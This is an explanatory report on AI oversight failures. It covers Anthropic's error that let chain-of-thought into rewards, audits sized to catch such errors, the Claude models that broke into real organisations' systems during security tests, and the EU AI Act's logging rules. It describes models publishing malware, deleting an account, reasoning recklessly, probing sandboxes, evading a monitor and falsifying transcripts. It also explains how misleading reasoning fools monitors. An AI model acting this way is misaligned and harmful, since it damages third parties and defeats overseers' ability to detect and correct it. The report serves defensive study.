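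where N is the number of items and a has no common factor with N. With ten items, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With a = 1, the items stay in their original order, so similar documents can arrive together. A very small or very large step through a long dataset can have much the same effect.

Marin returned to step 160,000, replaced the contaminated mathematics data and used a better shuffling method. It repeated all 32,000 steps, or 1.07 trillion tokens:

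| Test | First attempt | Repeated phase |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| WSC (working out what pronouns refer to) | 82.4 | 79.5 |

Marin changed the data and the shuffling together, and added more Python code at about step 174,000, so these scores don't separate the effects of the individual changes. After the repeated phase, the model also scored about seven points below the next-lowest model on GSM8K. Marin had suspected after the first attempt that the model's weakness in mathematics might have other causes, because its MATH score was also poor and the team had no reason to think that test was contaminated.

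## Claude's reward error: a breach of the approved training procedure

SmolLM3's low test scores led staff to a fault in its training. Anthropic's training error in several Claude models had no such obvious symptom. The error broke a rule that the reward in reinforcement learning should depend on what the model does, not on its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic (2025) confirmed this practice in a paragraph that it added to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 on 5 December 2025. The rule was therefore part of the approved range, although it applied to training rather than to the finished model.

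Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, disclosed the breach in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task), the code that calculates the reward had access to the model's reasoning. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

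### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

A model's reasoning can show misconduct that doesn't appear in its answer. In 2025, OpenAI gave a monitoring model access to the reasoning of a coding agent that had to make a program pass its tests. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

Suppose a coding model writes "I can't fix this, so I'll make the test pass anyway", and then does so. If the reward code receives that sentence and lowers the score, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence. The second option removes the evidence a monitor would use to detect the cheating. OpenAI has found in experiments that training can lead to this second outcome.

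The breach is hard to detect from the model's behaviour for the same reason. If the breach did harm, the model's reasoning would contain fewer alarming sentences, as would a better-behaved model's. OpenAI counted words in its models' answers to trace their habit of mentioning goblins to a reward, but this method cannot detect thoughts that a model has learned to leave out.

### A record of what the reward code received

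Even a full transcript of a training episode might not show the error. It would contain the reasoning, the actions and perhaps the score, but these could look the same whether or not the reward code had received the reasoning. Investigators need the reward input, which is exactly what the training software passed to the reward code.

Each saved input should include the episode number, the training step, the version of the reward code and the name of the environment. An environment is a set of tasks and the code that runs and scores them. Staff can then search the inputs for reasoning and count the affected episodes in each environment. Anthropic gave an overall share and named three task areas, so it must have had some way to trace the error. It did not explain in this passage how staff found the error, and it noted that it had removed some content to protect intellectual property.

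Before training, Anthropic checks environments for ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly, and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. Staff found and fixed many problems this way. But an environment can have clear instructions and a sensible reward and still pass the model's reasoning to the reward code, so staff have to check for that separately.

### A repeated failure

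Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeating this kind of mistake. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, pointed to a separate error that exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first Opus 4.6 error so that reasoning could not reach the reward again.

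Redwood speculated that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimated that someone could have noticed the main error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours of work, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. These are an outsider's estimates, but even ten times as much work would be small for a company training models of this size.

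Anthropic has since reported exposed reasoning in later models. A commenter on the forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* put the figure for Opus 4.7 at 7.8% of episodes. Anthropic released that model nine days after disclosing the error, so it had probably done most of the training before the disclosure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, from May, gives roughly 0.1% and attributes it to "technical errors". In August, Webull, an online broker that carries company news, reported an estimate of at least 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

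### How many samples an audit needs

Redwood's simplest proposal was to inspect the reward inputs of 100 random episodes. If a share p of all episodes is affected, the probability that n random samples include at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Mythos Preview, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. To have a 95% chance of including an affected episode, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

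samples, which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Model | Episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 99.97% | 37 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | At least 93.5% | 110 or fewer |
| Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% | About 10% | About 3,000 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

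Redwood was therefore right that a modest audit would have been enough to catch the main error. The 100 samples would have contained about eight affected episodes on average. An auditor who recognised only half of the affected inputs would still have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one. The auditor would have had to know that reasoning did not belong in those inputs, a condition Redwood included in its claim.

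Redwood acknowledged that the same audit would almost certainly have missed the earlier Opus 4.6 error. It also noted that a company may not have a representative sample of its environments until it has trained a model with them. An audit of Opus 4.6 might therefore have come too late for that model but in time for Mythos Preview.

### Sampling by environment

Auditors can find rare errors with fewer samples if they consider how the errors arise. A fault in an environment's code is likely to affect most or all of its episodes, so auditors will probably find it if they sample even a few episodes from that environment.

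Suppose a company trains a model in 400 environments, and a faulty one supplies only 0.01% of the episodes. An auditor who picks 100 episodes at random has a 1% chance of including one from the faulty environment. An auditor who takes two episodes from every environment reads 800 reward inputs and is certain to include it. If the fault appears in only a fifth of that environment's episodes, two samples have a 36% chance of exposing it, and the auditor would need 14 from each environment for a 95% chance. That makes 5,600 samples, still far fewer than the roughly 30,000 random episodes needed for a 95% chance of including the faulty environment at all.

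Auditors should also sample each version of an environment's code and each stage of training, because an engineer may introduce a fault halfway through a run, after the first check. Redwood suggested paying special attention to the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where the earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood also proposed a test that software could run on a large scale. Staff take a saved episode and change only the reasoning, leaving the model's actions and final answer as they were. They then run the reward code on both versions. If the score changes by more than it normally varies, the reward depends on the reasoning.

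Comparing the change with normal variation matters because some reward code uses another model as a grader, which may score the same work slightly differently each time. Suppose staff grade the original episode 20 times and get an average of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then insert "I'll invent the missing figures" into the reasoning, grade the episode another 20 times and get an average of 0.62. The standard error of the difference is about 0.016, so the fall of 0.08 is five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

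The inserted text has to be something a grader might reward or penalise. If staff only replaced one harmless sentence with another, the score might stay the same even though the grader was reading everything. They can check for exposure more directly by putting a random string in the reasoning and searching the reward input for it, which works even if the string doesn't affect the score.

A commenter on the forum copy argued that software developers had already solved this kind of problem with integration tests, which check that components work together. Such a test could run the random-string check whenever someone adds or changes an environment, and block the environment if the string reaches the reward code. Developers would then catch most faults before training, and could use random audits to look for any the test missed.

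### Whether the exposed reasoning could have changed the rewards

Another commenter agreed that the process was inadequate but doubted that it had affected training. The commenter argued that in computer use, office work and science, the reward depends on whether the model completed a task that software can verify. If the reward code only checks that a spreadsheet contains the right total, the model's thoughts don't affect the score.

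Others replied that a grading model might apply general rules of good conduct and penalise a stated plan to cheat, even if its main job is to judge whether the task is complete. Anthropic's account partly supports this reply, because the exposed reasoning reached preference models "in some cases". These models are trained to score answers by how highly people would rate them, so reasoning could well affect their scores. But Anthropic did not give the share of affected episodes that used one. The 8% is the share of episodes in which reasoning was exposed, and the share in which it changed the reward may be much smaller. Anthropic could settle the question by changing the reasoning in a sample of the affected episodes and scoring them again, if it kept those episodes and the old reward code.

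Anthropic considered it plausible that the error had affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without revealing its thoughts. Comparisons with earlier models offer some indirect evidence. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, earlier Claude models almost never succeeded when they reasoned at length, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time.

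The reward error is unlikely to explain much of that increase. Opus 4.7 had nearly the same share of affected episodes as Mythos Preview but was much worse at avoiding detection. Opus 4.8 avoided detection about as well as Opus 4.7, although its share of affected episodes was far smaller. However, these models also differ in ability and in other parts of their training. The forum commenter who compared the two Opus models added that Opus 4.8 had less control over the content of its reasoning than any Anthropic model in a while. Less exposure to the error may have made its reasoning harder to manipulate, but the reduced control could have other causes.

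### How much the safety assessment depended on reasoning

Redwood itself gave a reason not to judge Anthropic's safety work as a whole by these incidents. Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on being able to monitor a model's reasoning, so protecting that ability was not one of its top priorities. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in any leading model to report its reasoning completely and accurately. It based its assessment mainly on other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in tests and in real work within the company.

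This reply is reasonable, but Anthropic did rely on a narrower claim. It argued that Mythos Preview could not do long, step-by-step thinking about a topic without some of it appearing in the written reasoning, and that this would make complex secret tasks harder. One piece of evidence was that the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. A model that hid information in its exact choice of words would have done worse. The paraphrase test cannot show whether the model left something out of its reasoning, which is the main worry when reasoning affects rewards.

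### What can be done for models already trained

Repairing the code keeps reasoning out of future rewards, but it does not change the weights of a model that has finished training. Disclosing the error doesn't change them either, but it lets users and researchers treat the model's reasoning as weaker evidence and lets outsiders examine the company's explanation. OpenAI later discovered, with a new automated system, that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this error. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood reports that OpenAI shared a draft of its findings and revised it in response to the most important criticisms.

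Further tests could measure how much damage the error did. Anthropic has no copy of Mythos Preview trained without the error, but as a partial substitute it could take a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and briefly train two copies, one with reasoning in the reward input and one without. If both copies then cheated equally often on a set of difficult tasks, but the first mentioned cheating less in its reasoning, the likely cause would be the inclusion of reasoning in the reward input. A short run might still miss an effect that builds up slowly.

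Retraining from that checkpoint with repaired code would be expensive, but it would remove the direct effect of the error. Some of the effect might remain, because Anthropic starts a new model's training on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those transcripts could pass on a habit of leaving things out, much as OpenAI's fine-tuning data may have passed on the goblins, so staff would have to identify and exclude the suspect ones. Rewarding the finished model for more candid reasoning would be quicker but unsafe, because the reward would again depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

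Anthropic does not appear to have retrained any of the affected models. For Mythos Preview, this was defensible because the effect was uncertain and the safety assessment relied mostly on other evidence. Not retraining would be harder to defend for a model whose safety depended on monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic wrote that the errors it had found in its processes posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

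### Anthropic's later controls

Unlike the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from 24 July, does not mention exposed reasoning in its update on training. This may mean that the repair worked, but Anthropic did not say so there. Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Webull's summary says that Anthropic has introduced new controls intended to bring the share of affected episodes below 0.1%.

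That would be a large improvement on 8%, and Anthropic could check it with about 3,000 random samples. If none contained reasoning, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the share was below 0.1%. But an average over all episodes is an incomplete target. The earlier Opus 4.6 error would have met it, since it affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Redwood still thought that error might have influenced the model's behaviour, because it came near the end of training.

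## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for out-of-bounds actions

In July 2026, Anthropic found from its stored transcripts that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests that should have had no connection to the internet. Unlike the reward error, which left little trace in the models' behaviour, these break-ins were plain to see in the transcripts.

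The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open, and neither knew about it. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released products.

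The approved range was the practice network, but in the prompts Anthropic neither listed the systems Claude could attack nor told it to leave others alone. The statement about internet access only described the environment, so it gave Claude no instructions for what to do if the description was wrong.

Anthropic eventually found four incidents, covering seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each:

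| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name; in the worst run, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
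| Internal research model | Lost its practice target to an automatic shutdown, then broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, tried to end the task and could not, then entered an outside system and read one person's private information | The run used up its token allowance |

Anthropic tried to contact the victims of the first three incidents and reached two. Neither had noticed anything, so the transcripts were their first evidence of what a model had read or changed.

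### From 141,006 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI models. It examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents the next day. The evidence had been in storage since April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before the review, the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

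A small random sample will probably miss events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, so a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have needed to sample 39% of the transcripts, or about 55,000. The main reward error was far more common, so a hundred samples would have been enough to catch it.

Anthropic had agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the first three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the July review had missed. It contained the fourth incident, a run from January 2026. If Anthropic had applied its 30-day default for keeping customers' conversations, that transcript would have been deleted long before anyone searched for it.

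Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from security tests, many other evaluations, reinforcement learning and subagents (helper models that carry out parts of a task). It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

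Splitting the work this way saves money because a filter that looks for addresses costs less to run than a model that reads a transcript of a thousand actions. It also limits false alarms. If the second-stage reviewer wrongly raised an alarm on one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would produce about 481,000 false alarms by reading everything, but about 9,200 by reading only the flagged transcripts.

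### Why coverage matters as much as accuracy

A search can find an incident only if the transcript is in the search, the filter flags it and the reviewer recognises it:

share found = coverage × share flagged × share recognised

If the search covers 80% of incidents and each of its two stages catches 95% of those that reach it, the search will find 72% of incidents. A perfect reviewer would raise this to 76%, while complete coverage would raise it to 90%. In July, even a perfect reviewer could not have found the January run.

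Poor coverage is also harder to notice than poor accuracy. Staff can measure a reviewer's mistakes by checking some of its decisions, but the search results don't show which transcripts were left out. To find those, staff need a separate list of the transcripts that should have been included. The system that launches test runs could supply one, and staff could compare its count with the number of transcripts searched. Network records would also help, because they show which machines actually connected to the internet. A metadata field copied from the test's documentation would not have helped here, because it would have read "no internet access" for all seven runs.

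In July, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many to search and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. This was reasonable for a first warning to the victims but a weak basis for a total, which turned out to be wrong.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but limited check on the larger search. A search that missed half of all incidents would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four, and the staff who designed this one already knew what those four looked like. Staff could test the search more rigorously by planting several hundred altered transcripts containing different kinds of intrusion. If they planted 300 and the search found them all, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of similar cases.

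The filter may also have missed deviations it was not built to flag. For example, an agent that entered another team's machine over a private network might leave no public address in its transcript. The result is good evidence that Anthropic's stored runs contain few, if any, other break-ins over the internet, but weaker evidence about whether agents exceeded their permissions in other ways.

A search's coverage depends on the share of available transcripts it includes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. If those were all the transcripts it had, its coverage could be better than that of Anthropic's search of 481 million.

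### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that Claude had been misinformed about its surroundings and had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as a simulation.

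By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models. In September, it named two forms of misalignment. Biased reasoning is selective interpretation of evidence in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

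Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The open connection let the models reach real systems, and the misalignment helps explain why they went ahead. The two problems need separate fixes, because closing the connection would not change how a model behaves the next time a barrier fails.

Anthropic took some encouragement from a July finding that the internal research model, the newest of the three involved, had stopped when it recognised a real company. Researchers later restarted the model from that point in the transcript many times, letting it take up to ten actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the single outcome recorded in the transcript may have been an unlikely one. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about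 43% of the time. If the chances were linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic did not know which was closer to the truth.

### Resampling, step by step

The reruns are an example of resampling, in which researchers run a model again from a saved point in a transcript. Anthropic used it to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its surroundings were simulated. The researchers worked as follows:

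1. They chose action 67, where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software.
2. They restored the transcript up to that point, so that the model had the same history in front of it.
3. They edited or inserted a tool output just before the decision. In one version, details such as security certificates made the outside system look real. In another, they made it look simulated.
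4. They let the model continue for five turns, many times for each version. Another Claude model wrote the tool outputs, so the reruns touched no real system.
5. A grading model recorded whether the reasoning mentioned that the target might be real, and whether the model acted outside the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

| Tool output before the decision | Reasoning mentioned that the target might be real | Model acted outside the sandbox |
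|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | About 11% | About 45% |
| Edited to look real | About 88% | About 45% |
| Edited to look simulated | Almost never | About 45% |

If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. The edits changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. In one rerun, the model noted that the system looked like the real one, or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

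When told outright, in a single line, that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. This fits recklessness better than indifference to real harm, since the model acted when there was a substantial chance of hurting outsiders and stopped only when that was nearly certain.

The experiment has several limits. Invented tool outputs can differ from real ones in ways that affect the model's behavior. The reruns also began after the model had left its sandbox, so some of the misconduct may have been a continuation of what was in its history. A grading model can misclassify answers, though this matters less for comparing versions than for quoting a single rate. Small samples could also hide an effect. With 50 reruns of each version, for example, the attack rates would have to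 differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

To rerun the model accurately, the developer also needs everything the model could read at that moment. In long runs, software periodically replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. When Mythos 5 was asked whether it was affecting real systems, the share of "yes" answers rose from near 0% to about 40% after the second compaction. An investigator who had the original messages but not the summary would rerun the model with the wrong history.

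### Stated reasons and recorded actions

In its transcript, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test whether it could have recognized real systems, Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the other 27%.

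This is strong evidence that the model could recognise a real system, and somewhat weaker evidence of bias. The copies saw no earlier context, so they lacked the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. They also had to answer a question that the original model was free to ignore. Giving each copy the prompt along with the tool output would separate the effect of the false statement from the effect of the model's own commitments.

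Another test avoids part of this problem because it keeps the whole history. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software around action 1,400. Signs that the internet was real had accumulated throughout, so the evidence cannot justify the model's growing confidence that its actions would not affect real systems.

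The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to enter the real company's system, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Anthropic also used a tool that describes the models' internal activity in words. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, 44 were accompanied by internal signals that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as only weak support.

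Outside researchers reached similar conclusions about UK AISI's incident. Internet access was deliberate in that test, and Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

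### When a monitor believes the model

Misleading reasoning can also defeat automatic monitoring. Anthropic has an offline monitor, a model that reads transcripts afterward and flags dangerous conduct. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning in the transcripts led it to treat them as having no real stakes. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

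Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. When the monitor had to judge the actions alone, it flagged none of them. A safer design would run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alert if either run found a problem, though staff would have more false alarms to check. Anthropic says it will make the monitor more robust and has added another one for incidents of this kind.

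The second stage of the large transcript search could have the same weakness, because Claude was also the reviewer there. It did find the Mythos 5 incident, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Keeping logs out of the model's reach

Comparing reasons with actions works only if the record of the actions is accurate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Developers must therefore keep logs where the systems being logged cannot alter them.

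One way to protect a log from tampering is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but lets no one edit old ones. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and a routine check detects the change. The agent must not be able to write to that machine, because otherwise it could recalculate the whole chain.

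Neither measure helps if the entry was already false when it reached the log. An agent might make its tools report one command while running another, and the log would then preserve the false report. To catch this, investigators need a second record from a different source, such as a log of network traffic leaving the sandbox. If the network log shows an outside connection at 14:05 and the transcript doesn't, one of them is wrong. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four incidents.

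### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. It first built 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke such reasoning and ran each five times per model. A grading model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. But most older models scored worse than Mythos 5, so a general tendency towards biased reasoning does not explain why Mythos 5's incident was the most serious.

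Next, staff used classifiers to count examples in the training transcripts. Milder forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late, which suggests that the rewards were not encouraging the habit. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by noting that a website or application was simulated. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right about the simulation in those cases. Anthropic suspects that long experience of simulated environments may lead its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

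A falling count is only moderately reassuring because the classifiers could count only what the model wrote. The reward error, which also affected Mythos 5, may have trained the model to leave out its excuses.

The clearest lead came from an earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one with a few "alignment environments", tasks designed to teach a model appropriate limits. In one task, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained the other version without these tasks and penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions. This version did slightly worse in alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. OpenAI had made a similar choice with its flattering GPT-4o update.

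Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of alignment environments. On the scale from 1 to 10, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8. The released and new versions started from the same weights, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing different models. The company is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the environments out was a mistake. The result shows that more of this training reduces biased reasoning, but not that its absence caused the July incident.

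Flawed training tasks may also have contributed to Mythos 5's conduct. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems in ways that the company's released models did not. Such training can therefore produce this kind of conduct, but how much it contributed to Mythos 5's conduct is unknown.

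### Repairs to the tests and the training

Anthropic paused its external security tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Tests now run in a sandbox without internet access by default, and staff or partners must verify this before each evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator must determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

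The company also built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "the common failure" in the summer's incidents at several organisations "was that they weren't being monitored."

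Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, as expected of tools built afterwards with such cases in mind. A classifier that already existed in Claude Code is a fairer test of how well monitoring handles unfamiliar behaviour. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that transcript looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

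Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now follow similar practices. They must confirm that each exercise has a solution, since a model given an impossible task tends to try other ways to finish it. Their prompts must name the systems within scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

Anthropic's reruns support several of these rules. When researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. A notice that access was forbidden cut Opus 4.7's rate of action against the real company from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero.

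However, instructions can become less effective as a run continues. A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. The test inserted the reminder into a run that had already gone wrong, so a rule stated at the start might stay effective for longer. Even so, relying on one sentence in the prompt would be unwise in a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

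For later models, Anthropic has expanded its alignment environments and repaired or removed many of the tasks in which models made excuses. It had begun this work before the incidents. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a sign that it was trying to please whatever scored it. They discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks. In April, Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the company is tightening the rules for overruling warnings.

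### Testing newer models in a replica

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now built one. An auditor model simulates the outside world, and a run counts as severely harmful if the model being tested takes an action such as breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person.

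| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

If each figure comes from 150 runs, as Anthropic's description suggests, chance cannot explain the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors. The two-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance. Opus 4.7, an older model that attacked a real company in four runs, did better here than both, although its lead over Opus 5 is just within the range of chance. The improvement is therefore clear only in comparison with Mythos 5.

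The rates are hard to interpret because the auditor tries to provoke misconduct, which probably makes them higher than a fixed test would produce, and because nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly written that its surroundings were in some way fake. A model might misbehave in a replica it recognizes as fake but still behave well on the real internet.

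Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such misconduct as important evidence anyway. The incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a simulation when it was attacking real systems. A developer that discounted every harmful run containing that claim would have discounted all of these incidents.

In a second set of tests, models could finish coding tasks only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in every replica, but its chart for these tests shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%.

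### What outside investigators can examine

Companies may have to report serious incidents to regulators, but an independent account depends on what investigators are allowed to see. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This wider access matters because a company that selects the transcripts also decides what the investigation covers. Preparing for METR's investigation had already exposed the gap in Anthropic's July search. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

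METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic, on quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more inside information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they cannot check the main grounds for its conclusions.

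Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript with some redactions, so anyone can compare the model's reasoning with its actions and dispute the company's interpretation. Few outsiders can repeat the resampling, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. Searching for the cause would also require the training records.

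## The EU AI Act: which records must exist, and for how long

Anthropic chose to keep the 481 million transcripts it searched, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some records compulsory. Its logging rules cover only high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people from a distance by their faces. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The chest-scan model in the earlier examples would normally come under Annex I as a medical device.

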